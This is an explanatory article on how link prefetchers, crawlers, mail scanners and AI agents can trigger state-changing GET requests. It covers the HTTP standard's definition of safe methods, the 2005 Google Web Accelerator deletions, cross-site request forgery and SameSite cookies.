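# State-changing GET requests triggered by link prefetchers, email scanners and AI agents

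## How links become requests, and which programs follow them

A state-changing GET request fetches a web page but also makes the server do something a user would care about, such as deleting a record or using up a login link. Browsers fetch pages with GET, a method of HTTP, the protocol that carries traffic between browsers and web servers. The HTTP standard classes GET as safe, which means roughly that a client sending a GET request isn't requesting a change. Search engines, browsers and chat services rely on this when they open links that nobody has clicked. But many web applications make changes in response to GET requests, so a program built only to read pages can delete a note, confirm an address or cancel a subscription on those sites.

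Google Web Accelerator, which fetched linked pages before the user asked for them, made the problem of state-changing GET requests widely known in 2005. Email security software has since run into the same problem with login links. It now also matters for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out steps for a user, such as opening links. All of these cases depend on what a browser sends when someone clicks a link, and on which other programs can send the same request.

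### What a click sends

Suppose a note-keeping site lives at the made-up address notes.example, and one of its pages contains a link to this address:

```
notes.example/search?q=rent&year=2026
```

The part before the first slash is the host, the server that the browser has to contact. The path, `/search`, selects a page or a piece of code on that server. Everything after the question mark is the query string, a list of name and value pairs joined by ampersands. Here it holds a search word and a year. When a logged-in user clicks the link, the browser sends a short message, which in its older text form looks like this (a real browser adds more lines):

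```
GET /search?q=rent&year=2026 HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Cookie: session=8f2c1e
```

An HTTP request has a header and a body. In a GET request the body is empty, according to *Sending form data* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, so any data for the server has to travel in the address. This data can be a search word, the number of a note or a secret token. The server receives the full query string along with the path. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log these addresses and discusses how private data can leak through them.

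The third line ties the request to a person. HTTP is stateless by default: nothing in the protocol itself connects one request with the one before it. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* describes the usual remedy. The user submits a name and password, and if they are correct the server's response includes a cookie, a small piece of data for the browser to store, which contains a session ID. The browser sends that cookie back with later requests to the same site. The server looks up the ID and, if it is still valid, returns the user's own version of the page. A cookie that does this job is a session cookie. (The term has a second use, which MDN follows, for any cookie without an expiry date that the browser deletes when the browsing session ends.)

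The browser attaches the cookie automatically, by default even when the link is on another site. Cookies have a SameSite setting, and its default value, Lax, lets the browser send the cookie whenever the user navigates to the site that set it, wherever the user comes from. A stricter value withholds the cookie when the user comes from another site. Anyone with a valid session cookie can impersonate the user. MDN gives the example of a criminal who steals a session ID and uses it to take over a bank account.

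When the server receives the request, it runs the code its programmers attached to the path and sends back a response, usually a status code (200 for success) followed by the HTML of a page. Nothing in the protocol prevents that code from doing more than looking up information. The code can write to a database, send an email or log the user out, and then return an ordinary page.

### Forms and POST

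Brocklehurst (2015), in *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, recalls that early web users had two main ways to make a browser contact a server. Clicking a link sent a GET request and meant that the user wanted to see a document. Pressing a button to submit a form sent a POST request and meant that the user wanted the server to do something with what they had entered. A POST request carries name and value pairs in its body, and the server decides what to do with them. It can create a resource, update one or trigger some side effect, according to http.dev's reference page *HTTP Methods*.

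Forms can send GET as well as POST, and GET is the better choice for a search box, since a search changes nothing and the user may want to bookmark the results. Brocklehurst notes that a link cannot send a POST without JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. A user who sees the word "Delete" on a page cannot tell which method it uses, because a stylesheet can make a button look like a link or a link look like a button.

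### Deleting note 17

The notes site needs a control that deletes note 17. A programmer in a hurry might write it as a link:

```
<a href="/delete?note=17">Delete</a>
```

A click on it sends this:

```
GET /delete?note=17 HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Cookie: session=8f2c1e
```

The server checks the session cookie, finds that the user owns note 17, deletes it and returns the list of remaining notes. Built as a form, the same control takes a little more HTML:

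```
<form action="/delete" method="POST">
  <input type="hidden" name="note" value="17">
  <button>Delete</button>
</form>
```

Pressing the button sends this:

```
POST /delete HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Cookie: session=8f2c1e
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 7

note=17
```

The two versions work the same way for a person using the page, but they differ for programs that fetch addresses. In the link version, the address specifies both the action and the note, so any program that has the address and the user's cookie can delete the note by fetching it as it would any page. In the form version, the address is only `/delete`, so a program that opens it sends a GET request with no note number.

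Two mistakes can undo this protection. The first is leaving `method="POST"` off the form. HTML forms use GET by default, so the button would send the same GET as the link, with the note number in the query string. The second is letting the same server code handle both GET and POST. The short Python example in MDN's guide to forms does this for its greeting page, where it is harmless. But a delete function that accepts both methods, and takes the note number from either the body or the query string, would still delete note 17 when a program opened `/delete?note=17`. The server should refuse the GET with status code 405, which means that the address exists but doesn't accept that method.

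### The "Are you sure?" box

Programmers who keep the link version often add a confirmation in JavaScript:

```
<a href="/delete?note=17"
   onclick="return confirm('Delete this note?')">Delete</a>
```

The `onclick` code runs when someone clicks the link, before the browser sends anything. As O'Reilly's *Dialog Boxes* describes, the `confirm()` function displays a message with OK and Cancel buttons, waits for the user and returns true or false. If the result is false, the browser sends no request. If it is true, the browser sends a GET request for `/delete?note=17` that is identical to the one before and includes no information about the box or the answer.

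So a program that reads the page's HTML and requests the address in the `href` attribute bypasses the confirmation. This is true even if the program runs JavaScript, because the `onclick` code runs only when the link is clicked. The server cannot make up for the missed confirmation afterwards. MDN warns that a server cannot rely on checks that run in the browser, because it cannot verify what happened there. The confirmation box is not fully reliable for people either. MDN's *Window* reference notes that a browser may not display the dialog, for example when the user switches tabs, and that `confirm()` always returns false in a browser that is ignoring such dialogs. A person's click would then do nothing, although a direct request for the address would still delete the note.

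A confirmation page works differently because it involves the server. The link opens a page without changing anything, and the server deletes the note only when the visitor presses a button on that page that sends a POST request.

### Programs that open links

An automatic client is a program that requests a link without a person choosing to open it. Five kinds matter most here, and their differences determine what each could do to note 17.

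| Automatic client | What makes it open a link | Carries the user's session cookie? | Runs JavaScript? | Presses buttons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | It finds the address in a link on a page it has fetched | No | Yes, in Google's case | No |
| Browser prefetcher | The user starts typing an address or points at a link, or the site lists pages to load early | Yes, on the site the user is visiting | Only when it prerenders the page | No |
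| Link-preview fetcher in chat | Someone posts the link | No | Probably not | No |
| Mail scanner | A message containing the link arrives, or the recipient clicks it | No | Varies by product | Varies by product |
| AI agent | The model picks the link as a step in a task | Depends on the product; yes in the user's own browser | Yes, when it controls a browser | Yes, when it controls a browser |

Search crawlers discover pages by following links. Google's crawlers generally take addresses from the `href` attributes of links. They do not click buttons and, according to Google, generally do not trigger JavaScript that depends on a user's action. A crawler that found the delete link would therefore request it without triggering the confirmation box. The request would not delete note 17, because the crawler is not logged in. Google's rendering system, which builds the finished page, clears cookies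 between page loads, according to Google's *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*. On a site where anyone can delete notes without an account, the crawler's request would delete the note.

Crawlers can also use methods other than GET. Google (2026) explains that rendering a page includes running its scripts and processing the background requests they make, so its crawlers send some requests with methods such as PUT and DELETE. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Crawlers Send HTTP Requests* reports a Google figure that these two and three other less common methods make up under 1.5% of the total. If a page's script changes something as soon as the page loads, a crawler may therefore trigger that change, whatever method the script uses.

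Browser prefetchers are riskier for note 17 because they work inside the browser where the user is logged in. Prefetching means fetching linked pages before the user asks for them, to make browsing faster. MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, which documents the current way for a site to request this, distinguishes a prefetch, which downloads the page with a single GET and runs none of its scripts until the user goes there, from a prerender, which loads the page in an invisible tab and runs its scripts immediately. Chrome also prerenders some pages without any request from the site. Google's *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022) explains that when a user types in the address bar, Chrome starts prerendering once it is more than 50% confident of the destination.

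A site sets the rules for prefetching the links on its pages. Under the "moderate" setting, Chrome on a desktop computer requests a link's URL once the pointer has rested on the link for 200 milliseconds. If the notes site applied such a rule to all its links, a user could lose note 17 by hovering over "Delete". Links to other sites carry less risk because, under the same rules, Chrome prefetches a page on a different site only if the user has no cookies there. This excludes any site where the user is logged in by cookie.

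Link previews are the small cards with a title and an image that appear under a link in a chat. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, describes how services such as Slack and Discord build these previews by fetching any address that someone pastes, a practice known as unfurling. Slack says that its fetcher downloads as little of the page as it can, looking for descriptive tags near the top, and keeps the result for around 30 minutes. Reading those tags requires no JavaScript, though Slack does not rule out running it. Downloading only part of a page does not prevent side effects, because a server will normally have run the delete code before it returns the first byte.

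The fetcher runs on the chat company's machines and has no session cookie for the notes site, so it would reach only the login page if someone pasted a link to `/delete?note=17`. The same is true of a mail scanner, security software that opens links in email to check them for phishing or malware. Both become a problem when the address itself contains the credential. A single-use link for logging in or resetting a password contains a secret token that works once, without a cookie, for whoever opens it first. Mail scanners vary a lot between products, so a site cannot assume that they all send only a plain GET request.

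AI agents can take the widest range of actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* is a browser extension that clicks, types, fills in forms and reads pages the user is signed in to. It runs in the user's browser, which already holds the session cookies. Google's agents run on Google's machines, and in March 2026 Google introduced a separate label, Google-Agent, for the requests they make when a user asks them to navigate the web and perform actions.

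An agent's access to the user's logins depends partly on settings. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, had a virtual browser in which users could log in to sites, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page states that cookies persisted between sessions. In Atlas, a browser OpenAI has also retired, users could run the agent in a "logged out mode" that ignored existing cookies. Its successors also support account logins. Other agents have no browser, only a tool that fetches the text of an address, which makes them more like link-preview fetchers than like Claude in Chrome. They can open the delete link but cannot press the form's button. An agent in a signed-in browser can delete note 17 in either version, by following the link or by pressing the button.

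## What the HTTP standard means by a safe request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops HTTP and publishes the standard in numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (June 2022), contains the current definition of a safe method. A method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so that a client using it "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server.

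The standard classifies a request as safe based on what the request means, regardless of what the server's code does with it. `GET /delete?note=17` on the notes site is therefore safe in the standard's sense, even though the server deletes a note when it receives the request.

RFC 9110 lists four safe methods: GET; HEAD, for retrieving the headers of a response without the page; OPTIONS, for finding out what kinds of request the server accepts; and TRACE, for having the server send the request back as a test. The IETF separates these from unsafe methods such as POST, PUT and DELETE largely so that crawlers and prefetchers can work "without fear of causing harm" and browsers can restrict the unsafe requests that an untrusted page triggers. The IETF also recommends that browsers present safe and unsafe actions differently, so that users can notice an unsafe action before requesting it. Brocklehurst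 noted that a site's stylesheet can hide that difference.

RFC 9110 covers addresses like the one for note 17. Web software often puts an action in an address's parameters, as in the IETF's example, `page?do=delete`. If the action is unsafe, the site's owner "MUST disable or disallow" it for requests that use a safe method. In RFCs, a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement. The IETF warns that ignoring this rule results in "unfortunate side effects" when programs send a GET to every address they find to check links, prefetch pages or build a search index. The notes site can comply by refusing a GET for `/delete` with status code 405. Its address has the action in the path instead of the query string, but the same reasoning applies, and an earlier working draft edited by Fielding, a lead author of the HTTP standards, named both parts.

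### Effects the client did not request

A rule that GET must have no effects would be unworkable, because most servers log every request. People designing HTTP's caching rules discussed the problem in January 1996. Jeffrey Mogul voted for no side effects "except for retrieval charges". Kaphan (1996), writing from Amazon, generally agreed but pointed out that such a rule is hard to impose because forms can use GET. Rizzo (1996) objected that every request has side effects, including log entries, updated counters and possibly a charge, and that a client cannot tell what the other party does with the data it receives.

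The published standards avoid this difficulty by defining safety by what the client requests. Under RFC 9110, a method remains safe even if the server adds potentially harmful behaviour, because the client didn't request that behaviour and isn't accountable for it. For example, logging a request doesn't make it unsafe, even if the log fills the disk and the server fails. A click on an advertisement can also be a safe request, although it often charges the advertiser's account.

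Tying safety to accountability makes sense because a site's owner is better placed than a client to know what a request will do. Before sending a request, a client has only an address and perhaps some link text. The address `/delete?note=17` strongly suggests a deletion, but `/n/17/x` could run the same code. The site's owner wrote or chose that code and can decide which methods trigger it. *The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) defines an unsafe request solely by accountability, as one that causes side effects the user will have to answer for. It proposed a header that a server could use to mark a POST as safe to repeat. A browser could use that mark when reloading a page, but it wouldn't help a prefetcher decide whether to request an address for the first time, since the mark is sent with the response.

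The definition fits less well when a person clicks a link labeled "Delete". That person wants the note deleted, but the browser sends the same GET as a prefetcher would. Under HTTP, neither the person nor the prefetcher has requested a deletion, because "request" here refers to the meaning of the message, not the intention of whoever caused it. The server can't use the method to tell wanted deletions from accidental ones, so it can only require POST for all of them.

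### Safe, idempotent and cacheable

A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. Let *s* be the state of the server's data and *f*(*s*) the state that the client asks for. A request is safe if *f*(*s*) = *s* and idempotent if *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). Every safe request is therefore idempotent, but many idempotent requests are unsafe. For example, a DELETE request for note 17 is unsafe because it asks the server to delete the note, but it is idempotent because the note is still deleted if the request is repeated. A POST that adds a comment is neither safe nor idempotent, since sending it twice may leave two comments.

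If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client can resend an idempotent request without knowing whether the server processed the original. Idempotence does not justify sending the request unprompted, however. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, one correspondent listed GET, HEAD, PUT and DELETE as idempotent methods. Connolly, of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), protested that this was "missing the whole point". All four are idempotent, but only GET and HEAD are also safe.

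A cacheable response is one that software may store and reuse to answer a later request. This too varies independently of safety, as the properties in RFC 9110 show:

| Method | Safe? | Idempotent? | May a cache reuse the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS, TRACE | Yes | Yes | No |
| PUT, DELETE | No | Yes | No |
| POST | No | No | Only for a later GET or HEAD, and only with explicit permission from the server |

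None of these properties guarantees that a request is harmless. A safe request can still have a harmful effect that the client never asked for. A search form built with POST sends unsafe requests even if they change nothing important, and a client that knows nothing about the site has to treat each search as a possible change. The IETF advises clients not to resend a failed POST automatically unless they can tell that the request is idempotent or that the server never applied the original.

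### How the wording changed

The idea of a safe method goes back to RFC 1945, the 1996 specification of HTTP/1.0. RFC 2068, the first specification of HTTP/1.1, followed in January 1997. In its wording, GET and HEAD "should never have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval" (reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*). In June 1999, RFC 2616, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Fielding, Gettys and colleagues, 1999), replaced RFC 2068 and changed "should never" to a capitalised "SHOULD NOT". Willison (2005) questioned the force of that phrase in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*.

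RFC 2616 presented the rule as an established convention. It acknowledged that no one can ensure that a server won't produce side effects when it handles a GET, and noted that "some dynamic resources consider that a feature", a remark that dates from RFC 1945. Its passage on safe methods also urged client programmers to keep users aware of actions with unexpected significance, but gave site owners no comparable instruction about URLs that select an action.

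RFC 7231, also edited by Fielding, introduced the present definition in June 2014. It added the phrase "essentially read-only", the examples of the log file and the advertisement, and the absolute requirement on owners of addresses such as `page?do=delete`. RFC 9110 repeats the passage with minor wording changes. When Google Web Accelerator appeared in 2005, the standard in force had the "SHOULD NOT" but not yet the "MUST" for site owners.

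The revision also changed who is not accountable for side effects they didn't request, from "the user" in 1999 to "the client" since 2014. The older wording described search crawlers poorly, because no user picks the links they follow. The newer wording covers any program that sends the request.

### Practice and the question mark

Many sites didn't follow this convention, and RFC 2616 included a caching rule to account for them. A cache can sometimes answer a request from a stored copy without contacting the server. If the server has set no expiry time, the cache may estimate how long the copy stays fresh. RFC 2616 made an exception for addresses containing a question mark, because some applications had traditionally used them for operations with significant side effects. Caches were not to treat those responses as fresh unless the server gave an explicit expiry time. The copy of RFC 2068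 on Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia already contains the exception, and in January 1996 Kaphan had described caches that followed the same practice.

Suppose a site records votes through `/vote?item=5`. If a cache answered a voter's click with a stored page, the click would never reach the server and the vote would be lost. The exception prevents this by limiting when a cache may answer in the server's place, but it doesn't limit when a program may send a request. A prefetcher could follow the rule and still delete note 17. The rule also covers only URLs with a question mark, so it would miss `/delete/17`, which could run the same code.

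In April 2002 the mismatch between the convention and practice led to an argument on the mailing list of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which works out design principles for the web. Joshua Allen of Microsoft wanted to add a warning that systems should not rely on GET being safe, and argued that most crawlers and many caches already avoided addresses with query strings. Prescod (2002) replied that GET is required to be safe so that systems can rely on it, and that search engines could not exist otherwise. Prescod added that Google was already crawling and caching addresses with query strings. Nottingham (2002), later an editor of RFC 9110, asked how caching and crawling would work under Allen's advice.

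Masinter (2002), who co-wrote RFC 2616, had argued on the same list a week earlier that the server, not the method, ultimately determines whether a request is safe. But Masinter also thought that people running servers should expect crawlers and similar programs to fetch GET addresses in advance. Allen's warning described real sites accurately, but it gave automatic clients little to go on, because the method is the only general indication of safety they have before they send a request. The mismatch between the standard and real sites persisted. Nordstrom (2009) told the HTTP working group that GET and HEAD should not have side effects "but often have anyway".

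### The W3C's no-obligation principle

The Technical Architecture Group decided in favor of relying on GET. Its finding *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST*, edited by Jacobs (2004), states the principle that "agents do not incur obligations by following links". "Agent" here means software acting for a person, such as a browser, and the principle also protects that person. The finding gives the example of a website with the notice "by following the link to ABC, you agree to the following terms and conditions". Anyone else can link to the same page, so a visitor may arrive without having seen the notice.

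A site that wants agreement has to ask for it in another way. In the sequence Jacobs describes, the server first refuses access and links to an application form. The visitor accepts the terms by submitting the form with POST, receives credentials and uses them to request the material again. The finding does allow that someone who has already signed a contract, for instance with an employer, might legitimately take on an obligation by following a link that the contract covers. The obligation then rests on the earlier agreement.

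The finding advises programmers to use GET when an interaction is more like a question, such as a search or a lookup. It advises POST when the interaction is more like an order, changes something in a way the user would perceive, or is one for which the user is accountable. Using POST for everything would avoid accidental changes, but users couldn't bookmark search results or, as Jacobs adds, send colleagues a link to them.

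In May 2004, two months after the finding appeared, Connolly (2004) suggested that it might mention the question-mark exception near the no-obligation principle. The two are in tension because software can follow links freely under the principle, but some of those links perform significant actions under the exception.

### Hard cases

A page that displays its number of visitors changes with every GET. Jacobs treats this as safe because visitors commit themselves to nothing. The finding's test could suggest POST, since a visitor can see the number go up, so commitment evidently matters more than visibility here. The answer is less clear when the count affects the visitor. On a news site that allows five free articles a month, a prefetcher could use up the allowance before the reader opens anything. The reader would then lose the free articles without having agreed to anything. RFC 9110's clause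 about harm and loss of property might apply, but it sets no threshold.

RFC 9110 gives charging an advertiser for a click as an example of a side effect that is compatible with a safe request. A person who clicks the advertisement is asking for the advertiser's page and isn't responsible for the charge. The same reasoning covers a crawler that follows the link once. It is harder to apply to a program that opens thousands of advertisements, because the definition refers only to "reasonable use" and doesn't define that term. The definition also doesn't settle whether the advertiser should have to pay for a visit that no person made.

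RFC 9110 doesn't discuss webmail, and its definition of a safe request supports two answers on whether a GET that marks a message as read is safe. Opening a message is a request to see it, so the change from unread to read looks like something the server adds. But a safe request is one where the client expects no change, and users expect this change and rely on it to find new mail. The W3C test favours POST because the user can see the difference. If a GET marks messages as read, a prefetcher could mark some that nobody has opened, and the user might then miss one. A webmail site can avoid this by displaying the message in response to a GET and having a script send a separate POST once the message is on the screen. The script has to wait until then because a browser that prerenders a page runs its scripts before displaying it.

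**Signing out.** A "Sign out" link is an order, and the user notices the result, so the W3C test calls for POST. RFC 9110 leads to the same result if the server deletes a stored session record. Some sites keep no such record and sign the user out by having the browser discard its cookie. That isn't strictly a "state change on the origin server", but a program that opened the link in the user's browser could still sign the user out. The damage is usually small, since the user can sign in again, but neither test makes an exception for changes that are easy to undo.

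**Deleting a record.** The documents agree on this case. Deletion is a command with a visible and perhaps permanent effect, and RFC 9110 requires the site's owner to block it for GET. A prefetcher that opens a delete link has still sent a safe request under the RFC's definition, so the client isn't accountable for the loss.

### QUERY, a safe request with a body

Until 2026, a programmer who wanted to send a long search had to choose between a GET with the whole search in the address and a POST that looked as if it might change something. Jacobs noted that the IETF had discussed a "safe POST" as early as December 1996 without reaching a consensus. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), published in June 2026 as RFC 10008, added QUERY as a safe method for such searches. QUERY was the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes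 RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests*.

A QUERY request carries its search terms in the body, as a POST does. The search from the notes site would look like this:

```
QUERY /search HTTP/1.1
Host: notes.example
Cookie: session=8f2c1e
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 16

q=rent&year=2026
```

This keeps the search terms out of the URL, which may run into length limits and is more likely than the body to be logged. The method is also safe and idempotent by definition, so a client can resend the request after a broken connection, and a cache can store the result. Reschke and colleagues point out that software can't recognise a harmless search sent by POST unless it already knows how the site works.

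RFC 10008 defines the new QUERY method as safe in RFC 9110's sense, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change to the resource it is querying. The server may still create something, such as a temporary address where the client can fetch the results again. InfoQ expects adoption to take years, and ordinary links will still use GET regardless. Using QUERY also doesn't verify what the server's code does. A programmer could make `QUERY /delete` delete note 17, and a client relying on the definition could not find out before sending the request.

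## Prefetching with the user's login: Google Web Accelerator and its successors

A program that can send requests from a user's browser can do whatever the user can do on any site where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the session cookie to each request, so the site treats the program's requests as the user's own.

Ascher, a software developer, noted that unsafe links had passed as acceptable because neither search crawlers nor caching servers were logged in. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, made the same point in a comment on Jason Fried's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the weblog of the software company 37signals. He wrote that many developers had considered a login a good enough reason to depart from the standard's "SHOULD NOT".

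Crawlers caused damage on sites that allowed changes without a login. A commenter on Heinemeier Hansson's *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* remembered that the "Revert" links on the public site of Instiki, a wiki program, used GET, so ordinary crawlers followed them and rolled pages back to older versions. Behind a login, the same design could go unnoticed for years, until a program started following links from inside the user's browser.

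### May 2005

Google released Web Accelerator as a test version for Windows on 4 May 2005. The program ran on the user's computer alongside Firefox or Internet Explorer and passed page requests through Google's servers, which kept copies of pages. It also fetched linked pages in advance. Google (2005) said in a privacy notice from that October that it temporarily cached other sites' cookies when the user's requests included them.

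Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalled that prefetching had been one of the biggest research areas in web caching in the late 1990s, before the industry concluded that it wasn't worth the overhead for shared caches. Firefox already prefetched pages, but only those that a site had marked for prefetching, according to Mozilla documentation that commenters quoted under Fried's post. Web Accelerator also followed links that sites had not marked.

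On Thursday, 5 May, a few people told 37signals that their pages were "disappearing" from Backpack, an application for organising personal information that the company had launched that week. The staff were stumped at first, but then found that Web Accelerator was fetching the addresses behind links such as "delete this", despite their JavaScript confirmation boxes. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that users of Basecamp, the company's project management application, had also lost data. Fried, the company's president, told Hicks that 37signals had a block in place within 30 minutes of finding the cause. The block refused any request that the accelerator had labelled as a prefetch.

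A commenter on Jason Fried's post reported that the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from a company database that morning. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, told Hicks about repeatedly being signed out of Apple's .Mac webmail. Rumble attributed this to the sign-out link on each page shown after signing in. The accelerator fetched that link with Rumble's cookie, the server ended the session, and the next click led back to the sign-in page.

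A separate fault made the early reports harder to interpret. Google's servers were giving some people pages stored for other users, with those users' names on them. Google confirmed this for as many as five sites. One commenter on Jason Fried's post suggested that this might also explain the Backpack deletions, if somebody had clicked "Delete" on another person's page. But Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, told Hicks that people who saw such a page didn't have the other user's session cookies and couldn't act as that user. If so, clicking "Delete" on such a page would not have deleted anything, and prefetching with the owner's cookie remains the better explanation.

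Accounts differ on how many links the accelerator fetched. Jason Fried wrote that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page", but commenters who ran tests saw it fetch fewer links. One found that it fetched a link after the pointer had rested on it for about half a second, and another saw it fetch links near the one the user had just clicked. A third insisted for days that it fetched only the pages a site had marked, then conceded the point after others described what they had seen. Google's help page for site owners had encouraged that belief by explaining how to mark a link for prefetching without making clear that the program also chose links itself.

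Nobody published a count of the users who lost data. Fried mentioned "a few people" whose pages had vanished, and Hicks reported that "a few users" had complained about deleted accounts. Neither says whether 37signals could restore anything. Users of smaller applications may have lost records without connecting the loss to Google Web Accelerator.

### The question-mark rule

Mayer told Hicks that, as a precaution, Web Accelerator ignored links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform functions such as deletion would typically have one. Mayer at first thought most of the complaints were unsubstantiated, but after hearing about 37signals said that some sites might not be complying with a web standard the accelerator used, and that Google would have to redesign its prefetching if its assumption about the question mark was wrong.

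It was wrong, because no standard required sites to put a question mark in the address of an action. The caching exception for question marks in RFC 2616 reflected a habit of older sites, and by 2005 many programmers had dropped the habit. They preferred addresses that looked like folders, which are shorter and easier to read. The notes site could use either of these:

```
/notes/delete?id=17
/notes/delete/17
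```

Requests to both addresses can run the same code, but under Google's rule the accelerator would skip the first address and could fetch the second. The form of the second address doesn't show whether 17 is a value passed to a delete function or the name of a page.

This difference may explain why some developers couldn't reproduce the deletions. One commenter on Jason Fried's post ran the accelerator on several applications with GET delete links, including a test copy of the database tool phpMyAdmin, and lost nothing. After learning of the question-mark rule, the commenter thought that rewritten addresses such as `/delete/2/` had probably caused the deletions elsewhere. This remains an inference, because neither Fried nor Hicks gives the address of a link that deleted something. Another commenter believed that the accelerator also fetched addresses with query strings, which is some evidence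 against it.

If the rule worked as Mayer described, some of the most alarming predictions were mistaken. Heinemeier Hansson warned that phpMyAdmin could wipe a user's databases and that Google's Blogger could wipe all of a user's comments. But Blogger's link for deleting a comment had a question mark in its URL, so the accelerator should have skipped it.

Some actions need no value in the address at all. Chris Shiflett's *Google Web Accelerator Debate* (2006) contrasts two links on a shopping site:

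```
/delete.php?item=socks
/delete.php
```

The first removes the socks from the cart, and the accelerator would have skipped it. The second empties the whole cart, but the accelerator would have fetched it because its address has no question mark. It doesn't need one because the session cookie already identifies the cart. Sign-out links don't need one either. The cookie identifies the session to end, so the address can be as plain as `/logout`. That would explain Rumble's experience with .Mac, although Hicks doesn't give the address of Apple's sign-out link.

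The rule also excluded many harmless pages, such as the search `/search?q=rent`, which changes nothing. The accelerator skipped encrypted pages too, which kept it away from online banks. In 2005 many applications still used unencrypted connections after login, so this exclusion did not cover them.

### The October return

Google stopped offering the download within about a week of the launch. On its website, Google attributed this to a "maximum capacity of users", and a Google representative denied that security fears had anything to do with it, according to Digital Trends' *Google Pulls Plug on Accelerator Downloads*.

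The program returned in October 2005, and developers disagreed about whether it had become safer. Bicking (2005) wrote in *Google at it again* that the new version had made the problems "even worse", but then called it "somewhat improved" in the comments because it no longer fetched links with a question mark. According to Mayer, however, that rule was already in force in May. Either the rule hadn't worked reliably in the first version, or Bicking mistakenly thought it was new.

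The developers of WordPress, a program for running blogs and other websites, had a similar dispute on their mailing list. Bainbridge (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, dismissed the fear that the accelerator would delete users or posts, since it wouldn't prefetch an address like `index.php?action=delete&id=123`. Andrews, in the same thread, objected that the new version no longer labelled its prefetches, so the block that 37signals had recommended in May would fail. Both could be right, because only sites with path-style delete links, which have no question mark, needed the block, and it no longer protected them.

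de Bernardy (2005), also in *Google Web Accelerator*, raised a different worry. Amazon and many other sites changed what they displayed according to what a visitor had looked at before. A program that prefetched pages would record interest in products the visitor had never seen. No data would disappear, but the site's picture of its customer would be wrong.

Prodoehl (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, thought WordPress should follow the standard in any case. People argued for years over whether Google or the sites were to blame. Google released the last version of Web Accelerator in January 2008 and discontinued the product that October.

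### Forged requests

A prefetcher misuses the user's authority by accident. An attacker can do it deliberately, which developers call cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. Suppose the owner of note 17 is logged in to the notes site and opens an unrelated page on evil.example, which contains this line:

```
<img src="https://notes.example/delete?note=17">
```

To load the picture, the browser sends a GET request to the notes site. In 2005 it would also have attached the owner's session cookie. The server deletes the note and returns a web page, which the browser discards because it isn't an image. The attacker never sees the cookie or the response, and needs only an address that works for any logged-in user who owns the note.

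Google had the same weakness. A commenter on Jason Fried's post showed that a frame loading Google's preferences address would switch a visitor's Google language to Pig Latin. The risk persuaded Willison, who had earlier questioned how binding the "SHOULD NOT" was. In an update that a commenter quoted under Heinemeier Hansson's post, Willison wrote that a site that relied on its login for protection was exposed even without Web Accelerator, because malicious pages could "piggy-back your session".

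The usual defence against forged requests is a token, a random string that the server puts into its own pages and shares with one user. The server refuses any delete request without the right token, and an attacker on another site can't read it. Shiflett shows that this doesn't stop a prefetcher, because the token is already in the link. If the link were `/delete/socks/abcd`, where `abcd` stands for the token, the accelerator would request that whole address, and the server would accept the request. The server can use the token to check that the link came from the site's own page, but not that the user chose to follow it.

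Browsers have since added a defence of their own, the SameSite cookie setting. With the value Lax, the browser withholds the session cookie from most requests that another site triggers, but makes an exception when the whole tab moves to the new address with a safe method such as GET. An attacker can use the exception with one line of script:

```
<script>location = "https://notes.example/delete?note=17"</script>
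```

The tab goes from evil.example to the notes site, the browser attaches the cookie, and the server deletes the note. The user will probably notice that a different site has appeared, but by then the note is gone. The following table shows how Lax handles the cases discussed so far.

| How the request for note 17 arises | Does the browser send a Lax cookie? |
|---|---|
| A page on another site loads the delete address as an image or in a frame | No |
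| A page on another site submits the delete form with POST | No |
| A page on another site sends the whole tab to the delete address with GET | Yes |
| A page on the notes site loads the delete address as an image | Yes |
| A prefetcher follows a delete link on the notes site | Yes |

Lax therefore protects a site that deletes by POST much better than one that deletes by GET, because the exception is safe only if GET requests are not used to make changes, as the HTTP standard specifies. The fourth row matters for sites where users can post pictures. If someone adds a picture to a comment and uses the site's sign-out link as the image address, every logged-in reader may be signed out, because the request stays within the same site.

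SameSite=Strict withholds the cookie from all requests from other sites, but this makes visitors who arrive by a link from another site look logged out. Neither Strict nor Lax affects prefetching within the site.

### Prefetching in 2026

Browser makers learned from cases like these. Chrome doesn't prefetch arbitrary links on a page unless the site opts in, either with the long-standing `<link rel="prefetch">` tag or with speculation rules, which list the links the browser may load early. Dries Buytaert, who created the content management system Drupal, explains why in *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching*: a browser that prefetched `/logout` would sign the visitor out even if they changed their mind before completing the click.

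Speculation rules are now part of the HTML standard maintained by WHATWG, a group formed by browser makers. As of October 2026, they worked in Chrome, Edge, Opera and Samsung Internet, according to Seonio, a vendor of search optimisation software. Firefox supported them only in preview builds, and Safari had them off by default.

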